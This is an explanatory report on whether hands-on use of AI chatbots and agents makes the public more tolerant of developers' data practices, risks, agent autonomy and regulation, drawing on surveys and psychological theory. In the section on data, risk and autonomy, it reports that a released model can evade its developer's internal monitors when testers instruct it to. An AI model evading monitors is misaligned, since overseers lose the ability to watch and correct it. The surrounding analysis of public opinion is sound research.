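# Does using AI products change what the public will accept from AI developers?

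## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop artificial intelligence (AI) models and offer them to the public through products. These include chatbots, which answer questions in conversation, and, more recently, agents, which carry out tasks like booking or buying for a person. These companies also decide what data they collect from users, what risks they take in releasing a model, and how much their systems may do without supervision. The public can object to those decisions, as customers or voters, or tolerate them. Researchers have tried to find out whether hands-on use makes people more tolerant. Hands-on use means deliberately using an AI product oneself, not just hearing about AI or being affected by an AI system's decision.

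Both chatbot use and concern about AI have grown in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. In later Pew polling, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

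The first of these figures is approximate, because Pew reworded its question between 2024 and 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of adults were using large language models, the technology inside chatbots, weekly in May 2026. Three months earlier, Pew had found a much smaller share using chatbots at all. Three months of growth can hardly explain the difference, so it probably comes from wording and sampling. Both sources show that use is rising fast.

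If familiarity, meaning what a person gains from repeated hands-on use, led directly to acceptance, concern about AI in daily life should have fallen. But that concern is different from refusing to tolerate a developer's conduct, and individuals can change in ways that a national average doesn't show.

### Four meanings of "acceptance"

Acceptance is willingness to tolerate a practice. In research on AI, the word can mean a favourable view of the product, permission for the product to act or take data, trust in the developer, or opposition to regulating the developer.

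Favourable views of AI products are easy to find. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, three in ten American adults said chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), a technology reporter's account of OpenAI's new agents, describes how a sceptic was won over after a casual trial and recommends the agents as something "you need to try for yourself". The sceptic's change of view concerned what the product did for one user, not OpenAI's conduct as a company.

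Trust in AI developers has not risen with use. In 2024, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found the same share in 2026, after chatbot use had grown by about half. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, likewise found in *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) that Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders, though many use AI regularly, some for questions about health or household budgets.

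People's views on regulation are even more clearly distinct from how much they like AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 40% of frequent users felt more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who use it rarely or never. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the 66% among all adults, and so did 57% of people who said they love the technology.

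*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust in AI and support for regulation as separate variables, so the link between them can be tested. It hypothesizes that trust lowers support for both softer and stronger rules.

The four can diverge widely in one person. Ines, an invented user, runs a bakery. She uses a chatbot every day and would hate to lose it. She lets it read her suppliers' emails but not answer them, and she has switched off the setting that allows the developer to train on her conversations. She suspects the company would hide a serious fault if it could, and she would vote for a law requiring outside inspection of its models. A year later she lets the chatbot answer the emails unchecked, because checking them was a chore. She now permits more, but her opinion of the company and how she would vote have not changed. A researcher who looked at her settings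 would correctly report growing acceptance, and a pollster who asked her about regulation would correctly report none.

Real respondents can split in a similar way. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports on three survey waves. Between the second and third, ratings of how securely AI systems handle data fell from 5.5 to 4.9, while acceptance of AI as a legitimate tool for professional work rose.

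Researchers on renewable energy faced this problem earlier. *Social Acceptance of Renewable Energy Innovation* (Wüstenhagen et al., 2007) divides acceptance into three kinds: socio-political (among the public and policymakers at large), community (among people who live near a project) and market (among buyers and investors). The division suits wind power because people who approve of the technology in general may not approve of a wind farm nearby, as *Wind Energy The Facts* points out.

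The term "acceptance" can cause confusion because, in the technology acceptance model, it means the intention to use a product. Psychologists and information-systems researchers apply this model to new products, and *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) applies it to smart devices. A person can score high on acceptance in this sense and still object to much of what the manufacturer does.

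### Data practices, risk and autonomy

People also accept or reject particular things, and three of them matter here.

Data practices cover what user data a developer collects, keeps, trains on and shares. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* specifies that training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for business and education plans, and that opting out applies only to new conversations. Permission is hard to interpret when training is on by default. Someone who leaves it on may approve of the training, may never have found the setting, or may be resigned, which means they object to the practice but put up with it because refusing seems useless.

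The risks that AI developers take often fall on people other than their users. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, if suitably equipped, can find unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even where defences are strong and without human direction. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release and disclosed that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to try. Accepting this risk means tolerating the release under these conditions. Everyday use, such as asking for recipes, teaches a person almost nothing about whether the safeguards will hold.

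Autonomy is how much an AI system does without a person approving each step. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that Dots use read-only tools for unprompted background research, that users can write rules to block an action or require approval for it, and that Dots leave sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, to the user. According to Ortiz, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus subscription in December and let them sign in to websites through a password manager. American Plus users also gained a way to buy things inside ChatGPT, which still requires their approval.

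Repeated use exposes a person to these three things unequally. Someone with a Dot may see approval requests every day but the data setting only once. The same person may never notice the cyber capability of GPT-6 Astra, the model on which OpenAI launched Dots. People may therefore grow more comfortable with autonomy without growing more comfortable with risk. They have even less contact with frontier development, the building of the most capable models, because it includes models the public has never tried.

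### Why a gap between users and non-users is not yet an effect

The easiest evidence to collect is a comparison of people who use AI with people who do not. In Navigator Research's data, 40% of users and 11% of non-users feel more hopeful than anxious, a difference of 29 percentage points. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group (the share with it over the share without it) by the odds in another. Here it is about 5.4, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated proportion of repeated samples, usually 95%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 52% are more concerned than excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 50.2% to 53.8%.

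That interval accounts only for sampling error. A gap can be far too large to be explained by sampling error even if using AI did nothing to cause it.

The most obvious alternative explanation is selection, in which people who already favour AI are the ones who take it up. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) surveyed software developers and found somewhat higher trust in coding agents among heavier users. It describes the pattern as change that comes "with more experience". A single survey cannot establish that experience raised trust, because developers who trusted the agents from the start may use them more.

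Reverse causation continues after people first try AI. A user whose opinion improves for some unrelated reason may use AI more, and one whose opinion worsens may stop, so heavy users would tend to view AI favourably even if use itself had no effect. The technology acceptance model assumes that attitudes drive use. In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, attitude predicted intention to use smart technologies with a standardised coefficient of 0.65, meaning that an attitude one standard deviation more favourable went with an intention 0.65 standard deviations stronger, other variables in the model being equal. Treating a correlation between use and attitude as the effect of use assumes the opposite direction, and data from one moment cannot show which direction is right.

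Other factors, such as age, may also affect both use and opinion. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), but under-30s most often expect AI to harm society (48%, against 37% of people aged 50 and over). A raw comparison of users and non-users therefore mixes young people's pessimism into the users' answers, and could hide it if use makes people more favourable to AI. Age makes little difference to views on the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center found that between 61% and 65% of every age group think AI is advancing too quickly. The national figure was much the same in October 2026, at 64% in an AP-NORC poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

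Financial confidence may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Navigator Research found that 44% of people who were confident about their finances or the economy were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 23% of the economically anxious. If confident people also use AI more, a raw comparison of users and non-users overstates how much using AI improves people's views of it. Education could have the same effect, since office jobs that require a degree also expose people to chatbots. Analysts can adjust for these traits only if the survey measured them.

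Trends over time may reflect period effects, which are changes that affect users and non-users alike, such as those caused by news coverage. Most of the rise in American concern about AI came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and in 2023 only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. If those users alone had caused the 14-percentage-point jump, nearly four in five of them would have had to switch from other views to concern within months. News about AI is a more likely cause.

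Because of period effects, the rise in both AI use and concern in the national figures does not refute the idea that use makes people more accepting. Suppose 20 people in 100 use AI, and 30% of users and 50% of non-users are concerned, for a total of 46 people. Alarming news then raises concern by 20 percentage points in both groups, while the number of users grows to 50. Now 25 users and 35 non-users are concerned, for a total of 60. Concern has risen along with use, even if taking up AI made each new user less likely to worry than they would otherwise have been.

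### What each research design can rule out

Researchers have five main ways of dealing with these alternatives, and each leaves some of them standing.

| Design | What it compares | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section | Users and non-users at one time | Differences in traits the survey measured, such as age | Selection on unmeasured traits; reverse causation |
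| Repeated cross-section | New samples at several dates | The possibility that opinion in the population stood still | Who changed; period effects |
| Panel | The same people at two or more dates | Stable differences between people | Other events in their lives; period effects, unless some members do not use AI |
| Experiment | People randomly assigned to use AI or not | Selection, reverse causation and period effects | Whether brief, assigned use resembles years of chosen use |
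| Usage records | What users permit over time | Faulty memory and insincere answers | Motives; the views of non-users and of people who quit |

Pew's trend in concern serves as a repeated cross-section because it compares national totals from one survey to the next, even though Pew draws its respondents from a standing pool of members, the American Trends Panel.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) is a panel study that followed the same 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while their average positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their average negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. They were therefore relying on AI more while feeling less strongly about it in either direction. It is harder to say why their attitudes weakened, because they all lived through the same year of AI news, and a before-and-after comparison within one group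 cannot separate the effect of that news from the effect of use.

Usage records show what people do, which can differ from what they say, but not why they do it. A user may stop reviewing an agent's purchases because they have good evidence that it buys the right things. They may also stop because of habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt or a risk as it recurs without harm, and the records would look the same.

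Only random assignment yields a treatment effect, the difference in outcome between people assigned to use AI and people assigned not to. But an experimenter who gives people a month's subscription can't reproduce the effect of several years of habitual use. It is also difficult to keep the comparison group away from AI, because 60% of American adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of their search results.

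## Why use might raise, lower or leave unchanged what people accept

Psychologists and political scientists studied familiarity for decades before chatbots existed. Most of their theories suggest that people grow more tolerant of what they use. But research on reactions to machine error suggests that people grow less tolerant, and research on political opinion suggests that private experience rarely affects what people want from government.

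### Liking a product and judging its risks

The simplest theory is the mere exposure effect. Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. "Mere" exposure means only that the person can perceive the thing, whether or not anything good comes of it.

In one of Zajonc's experiments, participants saw and pronounced invented words up to 25 times. They then heard that the words were Turkish adjectives and guessed, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. Each of the 12 words got better ratings from participants who had seen it more often. Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese characters, which participants could not pronounce and saw for about two seconds at a time. He found the same effect for every character but one.

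Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 to 10 added about as much as going from 10 to 100. If the same is true of chatbots, their appeal should grow quickly in the first days of use and hardly at all by the third year. Mere exposure could then help explain a gap between beginners and people who have never tried AI, but it would explain little of any gap between weekly and daily users.

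The theory fits AI use imperfectly. People who have never opened ChatGPT still see its name in the news, so mere exposure should make them like it more too. People who use it also learn from the results, such as a helpful answer or a wasted afternoon. Zajonc made a similar point about studies of contact between racial groups, which could not separate exposure from the cooperation and rewards that came with it. Someone who likes a product may also still refuse to let its developer train on their conversations.

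Using AI products could lead people to accept more from AI developers through the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people draw on their feelings about a thing to judge how dangerous it is. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people tended to rate technologies they considered beneficial as less risky, especially under time pressure. Telling people only about a technology's benefits could also lower their estimate of its risks.

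The affect heuristic predicts that people who enjoy a chatbot will think its developer's conduct is safer, even if they have learned nothing about that conduct. It could affect more judgments than the other theories suggest, because people who feel good about "AI" in general may also look favorably on data practices, agents and even unreleased models. But the effect may not be that broad. In Navigator Research's polling, most people who said they love AI still wanted more regulation of it.

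### Familiar risks, chosen risks and useful tools

Research has also examined which risks people tolerate. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued from accident and economic data that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to judge how much risk would be acceptable. Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people take it voluntarily, whether it is new and whether it inspires dread. This method became known as the psychometric paradigm.

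Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two dimensions of perceived risk that emerged from this work. "Unknown" risks are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. "Dread" risks are uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and imposed on people who did not choose them. Nuclear power scored high on both. Regular use should make AI seem less unknown, and users have at least chosen the risks of using it.

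But Slovic found that the wish for strict regulation followed dread much more closely than unfamiliarity. Using a chatbot every day doesn't make a cyberattack less catastrophic or give its victims a choice. The psychometric paradigm therefore predicts that use will make people more tolerant of everyday risks, such as a wrong answer or an embarrassing email, but do little to change what they want done about frontier development.

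Users also have an interest in keeping a tool that helps them, and this kind of interest can strongly affect opinion. *Self-Interest and Public Opinion Toward Smoking Restrictions and Cigarette Taxes* (Donald Green and Ann Gerken, 1989) found that smokers opposed these restrictions and taxes far more than non-smokers did.

AI users have less reason to oppose regulation in general, because many proposed rules would take nothing away from them. Ines, the invented baker of the previous section, would lose her chatbot if a law banned it, but not if a law required outside inspection of the developer's models. If she acts on self-interest, she will oppose the ban and be indifferent to the inspection. She will also accept training on her data if she can't get the service without it, which would be a trade rather than resignation. A poll with questions only about "more regulation" can't measure these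 differences.

### What a thousand uses without harm can teach

People may also become more accepting because they have learned that a product is safe. Suppose someone has used a chatbot *n* times without harm, and call the chance of harm on each use *p*. If *p* stays constant and the uses are independent of one another, the probability of *n* harmless uses in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

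(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 harmless uses, the upper bound is about 0.3% per use.

The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't establish that. At a rate of 0.3%, the next 1,000 uses would cause three harms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. That may be acceptable when the harm is as small as a misspelt name. After an agent has sent 1,000 good routine emails, a user can reasonably let it send more routine emails unchecked.

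The calculation is much less reassuring about rare, severe harm. If a disaster happened once in every 10,000 uses, about 90% of people would still be unharmed after 1,000 uses. If each disaster cost $50,000, the average cost would be $5 per use, more than many uses are worth. A person would need 3 million harmless uses to bring the upper bound down to one in a million, far more than anyone will make in a lifetime.

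Even pooled across all users, billions of harmless conversations are weak evidence about some of the worst harms. Harms such as the theft of a powerful model would come from building or releasing the model, not from any one conversation, so each model counts as roughly one trial, however many people use it. After twenty releases without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk would still be about 14% per release.

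Even that figure applies only while the system and the tasks stay much the same, and the next model may be more dangerous than the last. Harmless uses therefore have to be counted afresh for a stronger model. GPT-6 Astra crossed a new threshold in cybersecurity capability, so years of harmless use of earlier models provide little evidence of the risk it poses.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned about gambles by sampling them gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many had never drawn the rare outcome. Using AI products could mislead people in the same way, making them more tolerant of severe risks even though their experience is evidence only about minor ones.

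The calculation also holds only if people notice harm when it occurs. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot set to argue for right answers, wrong answers or a mixture. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate chatbot was persuasive 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21%. Among those who got no feedback, the accurate chatbot was persuasive 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

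Trust in the accurate chatbot did not build up gradually either. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the chatbot from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Uneventful use may therefore preserve people's initial trust more than increase it. Misuse of personal data is even harder to notice than a wrong answer, because users may never learn where their conversations ended up.

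### Seeing the machine make mistakes

Use can reduce trust when mistakes are visible. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first study, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

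The model was more accurate than the participants, but those who had seen its predictions were less likely to bet on it. Their average confidence in it was 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing human forecasters make mistakes, often larger ones, did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose a human. The same aversion appeared in all four studies that varied what people saw. Among participants who had watched the model beat the human, the effect remained statistically significant in three of the four.

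This is good evidence that people punish visible errors, but weaker evidence that AI users will become less accepting, partly because the effect may wear off. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days. At first, participants used inaccurate advice much less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human, but this difference faded over time.

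People may also react less sharply to errors by today's AI tools. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

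If the tool kept the same success rates, using it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five failures in ten. This value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have lowered their bids throughout, but they did not abandon it for making mistakes.

People don't always prefer humans to AI to begin with. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined experiments from two decades, with 76,142 participants, and found a slight average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They say this aversion depends strongly on context and is changing fast. MIT Sloan reports that another review, of more than 160 studies, found that people favoured AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. A preregistered experiment by Antoniou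 (2025), *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when participants evaluated answers to economic questions. These studies examine preferences between AI and people, so they don't directly test whether seeing errors reduces trust.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Users who can edit an AI agent's drafts or veto its purchases may keep trusting it after errors that would otherwise make them stop using it. Being able to edit or veto could also make them comfortable with more autonomy than their small amount of control justifies.

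### When experience stays private

The theories so far assume that a person's experience of a product affects their views on wider questions. The political scientist Diana Mutz gave reasons to doubt this in *Contextualizing Personal Experience* (1994), a paper on unemployment. People often don't connect what happens to them with their political judgements unless news coverage or political leaders do so for them. Someone who loses a job may blame the manager, and think of government policy only after hearing that thousands of others lost theirs.

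Many experiences with AI have private explanations of this kind. If Ines's chatbot orders the wrong flour, she may blame the chatbot or her own instructions, but she is unlikely to conclude that the country needs a new regulator. Saving an hour a day with the chatbot also gives her no obvious reason to think a regulator is unnecessary. Mutz's account predicts that use will have little effect on support for regulation, and an experiment that gave workers an algorithmic "boss" found no effect on their support for AI in public policy. Under Mutz's account, use could still change what Ines permits her chatbot to do, because those decisions are private.

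It also predicts that use should matter more among people who follow news about AI, and that the direction of its effect should depend on what that news reports. For example, reports of agents draining bank accounts could turn a user's minor annoyance into a political opinion.

However, a finding of no average effect would not prove Mutz right. Some users may become more accepting because they like the product while others become less accepting because it failed them, and the two changes could cancel out. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare users who had good experiences with users who had bad ones. If personal experience does not affect views on policy, the two groups should hold similar views.

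### Familiarity and knowledge

Someone can use AI every day without knowing how it works or what its developer does. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that people with practical experience of particular AI applications tend to have more positive attitudes towards them. Its evidence on AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge about AI, is mixed, and such knowledge may even reduce acceptance.

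Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more inclined to use it. The first study compared 27 countries, and the others gave multiple-choice tests to students and online participants. In the third, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. For each extra correct answer on a 17-question test, average usage was 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale. Test scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use.

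Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a poem are more likely to feel awe when it does. The link between low literacy and receptivity reversed for tasks that people don't associate with distinctly human qualities, as this explanation would predict. But none of the studies taught anyone about AI, so they cannot show that learning more would make a person less receptive.

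People can also be receptive to AI without thinking it safe. In the fifth study, people with lower literacy were more interested in AI products even though they were more afraid of AI's effects on humanity and thought it less capable. This fits poorly with the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who are drawn to a technology will see less danger in it. The comparison between countries comes closer to measuring acceptance of developers. In countries with lower AI literacy, more people agreed that they trust companies using AI as much as other companies. But countries differ in many other ways, and a company that uses AI may not develop it.

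*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data from the third study and confirmed the overall pattern, but found that it depended mainly on which tools people had tried. For image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps, people who scored one standard deviation higher on literacy had about a third lower odds of having used a tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the relationship was not statistically significant after adjusting for age, income and several other traits, though it was significant with the original study's control variables.

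This makes the third study weak evidence about chatbots, which are what most people now mean by using AI. It doesn't weaken the other six studies, because they measured receptivity in different ways. It also shows why researchers should measure use and knowledge separately. A survey that asks people how "familiar" they are with AI could group a daily user who knows little about it with an expert who avoids it.

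### Predictions for what people accept

The table shows what each theory implies for someone who starts using AI regularly. Mere exposure and algorithm aversion are theories about liking and reliance, so their predictions for data practices, risk and regulation hold only if people's feelings about the product extend to its developer.

| Theory | Data practices | Risk | Autonomy | Support for regulation |
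|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Slightly more tolerance, mostly early on | Slightly more tolerance, mostly early on | Slightly more permission, mostly early on | Slightly lower |
| Psychometric paradigm | More tolerance of practices the user knows and chose | More tolerance of everyday risks, little change for catastrophic ones | More permission for familiar tasks | Little change while dread remains |
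| Affect heuristic | More tolerance if the user likes the product | Lower perceived risk, even where the user has no experience | More permission | Lower |
| Self-interest | More tolerance if sharing data is the price of the tool | More tolerance of risks that fall on others | More permission where it saves effort | Lower only for rules that threaten the tool |
| Learning from uneventful use | More tolerance, because misuse is hard to notice | More tolerance, justified only for common and visible harms | More permission for repeated tasks | Lower for everyday uses, with no sound basis for a change on frontier development |
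| Algorithm aversion | Less tolerance if errors make the developer seem careless | Less tolerance after visible errors | Less permission after visible errors, with some recovery over time | Higher if users blame the developer |
| Disconnected personal experience | No change in views on policy | No change in views on policy | Private permissions may change | No change unless news or politicians make the link |

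## National surveys of users and non-users

Frequent users of AI are much more hopeful than non-users about what it will bring, but the two groups differ little or not at all on questions about privacy, jobs and regulation. People who are already hopeful about AI may be more likely to use it, which could explain much of the difference. Surveys repeated over several years can still show whether the public has grown more accepting as use has spread.

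### How far apart users and non-users are

In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they saw AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that people learn to use to improve their lives, or as very different from earlier technologies and a threat to people and society. They split evenly, 49% to 49%. According to Gallup's *AI*, 71% of daily users of generative AI (programs like ChatGPT that create text or images) chose the first view, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Gallup suggested that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow".

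The gap was 36 percentage points for generative AI, 27 for voice assistants such as Alexa, and about 20 for smart devices and for personalised content such as film recommendations. Nearly two-thirds of adults used personalised content at least weekly, while fewer than a third used generative AI that often. Personalised content comes built into apps that people open for other reasons. The gap is smaller where use depends less on liking AI, as we would expect if people who already like AI are more likely to choose to use it. But talking to a chatbot may also be more persuasive than getting a film recommendation.

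The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. It grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. In the summer survey, 21% were non-users, 45% were light users (once to "a few times") and 34% were heavy users ("many times" or almost every day).

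| View (% of each group) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact on the US will be positive | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| Impact on medical research will be positive (Feb.–Mar.) | 31 | 52 | 72 |
| Impact on education and skills will be positive | 14 | 23 | 44 |
| Impact on jobs will be negative | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Impact on privacy and data security will be negative | 68 | 69 | 69 |
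| Impact on children's safety online will be negative | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 13 | 8 | 6 |

Among heavy users, 29% expected AI to be good for the country and 29% expected it to be bad. Among non-users, 54% expected it to be bad.

The affect heuristic, described in the previous section, predicts that people who feel good about a technology will see more benefit and less danger in it. The survey results fit the prediction about benefits well. Heavy users were 41 points more hopeful than non-users about medical research, even though writing emails with a chatbot teaches people little about drug discovery. The results fit the prediction about dangers poorly. Heavy users were just as pessimistic as non-users about privacy and jobs, and only somewhat less pessimistic about children's safety.

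Part of the gap in hope between users and non-users exists because more non-users have no opinion. On medical research, 23% of non-users were unsure, compared with 5% of heavy users. Someone who starts using AI may therefore be forming a view for the first time rather than dropping an objection.

### Support for rules and bans

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The 95% confidence interval for that 8-point difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the true difference could be zero. The 20-point difference in overall hope is clearer, with an interval of about 13 to 27 points. Heavy users were also the least likely to say "too little" in the spring, at 60%, against 70% of light users and 67% of non-users. This is only weak confirmation, because most of the respondents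 were the same in both surveys. Navigator Research's polling, described earlier, likewise found only slightly less support for more regulation among frequent users than among all adults.

Heavy users who did not say "too little" mostly said "about the right amount" (29%, against 15% of non-users). Very few wanted less regulation. Non-users were about twice as likely as heavy users to say that the government had done too much, perhaps because some non-users distrust government as well as AI. Heavy users were therefore somewhat more satisfied with current rules, but there is no sign that they were more likely to want developers left alone.

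Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that could feel and perceive. Most respondents thought it unlikely that such systems existed yet, so the questions were about frontier development rather than a familiar product. Two-thirds wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, but only 31% supported banning them. People who used generative AI more were more supportive of building such systems and less supportive of banning them.

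This is the most direct survey evidence that AI use is associated with tolerance of frontier development, but it is limited. It comes from exploratory regressions, which estimate the link with AI use while holding other traits, such as age and political views, constant. Each respondent saw only half of the 14 policy statements, so each statement received fewer than 400 answers. The survey was also conducted when chatbot users were a smaller and probably more enthusiastic group. Still, the result is consistent with what the self-interest theory predicts for bans.

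### Knowledge and trust

Factual knowledge appears to work differently from use. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who correctly answered all three of the survey's factual questions about AI agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation, as did people who saw AI as a high risk. The analysis adjusted for age, education, income and several attitudes, but not for how often people used AI.

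A separate survey suggests why use and knowledge might have opposite effects on attitudes to AI. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans realistic scenarios in which an imaginary chatbot went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developer, such as improper data collection. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. This may be because people who use a chatbot see many of its answers but learn very little about the company behind it.

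Lundgren and Tallberg also tested whether people who trust technology firms see less need for regulation, and found no significant link. This counts against the hypothesis in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that trust lowers support for rules. The result may not be conclusive, because agreement that AI "requires regulation" was high in every country, leaving little room for trust to make a difference. A question about a costly or strict rule might divide people more.

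However, Lundgren and Tallberg did give respondents harder choices, between pairs of proposed regulations that varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. Because the features were randomised, the experiment is good evidence of which rules people prefer, but it can't show how using AI affects that preference.

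### Why some people stay away

Gottfried and colleagues collected direct evidence of selection by asking non-users why they avoid chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about what would happen to their personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45%, and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%. Two-thirds said they were unlikely to start using one within a year.

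More than half of non-users stay away largely because of data practices. These people would make non-users look less accepting than users even if using a chatbot changed no one's views. Some of them may be former users who quit after a bad experience. In that case, use did affect them, but it made them less accepting, while the gap suggests that use makes people more accepting.

Not all users are enthusiasts either. Only 36% of chatbot users in the same survey enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, while 25% enjoyed it not too much or not at all. Among users with jobs, 63% used chatbots for work, and some of them may have had little choice. People whose employers expect them to use AI should be less likely to have started out of enthusiasm, so they are a useful group to study.

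Differences in age and income complicate the comparison further. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation rises with both. Chatbot users tend to be younger, which predicts less support, but also richer, which predicts more. In Pew's data, 66% of upper-income Americans use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income Americans. Annenberg's breakdown by use doesn't adjust for age or income, so the 8-point difference on regulation could be larger or smaller than any effect of use.

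### What growing use should do to the average

If using AI does make people more favourable, the national average should rise as more people use it. Let *s* be the share of adults who use AI, *u* the share of users with a favourable view and *n* the share of non-users with one. The national share with a favourable view is

average = *s*·*u* + (1 − *s*)·*n*,

which is the same as *n* + *s*·(*u* − *n*).

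Pew's figure for chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If users were 20 points more favourable than non-users, use caused the whole gap, and nothing else changed, average favourability would rise by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. This gain is modest because about five in six adults neither started nor stopped using chatbots.

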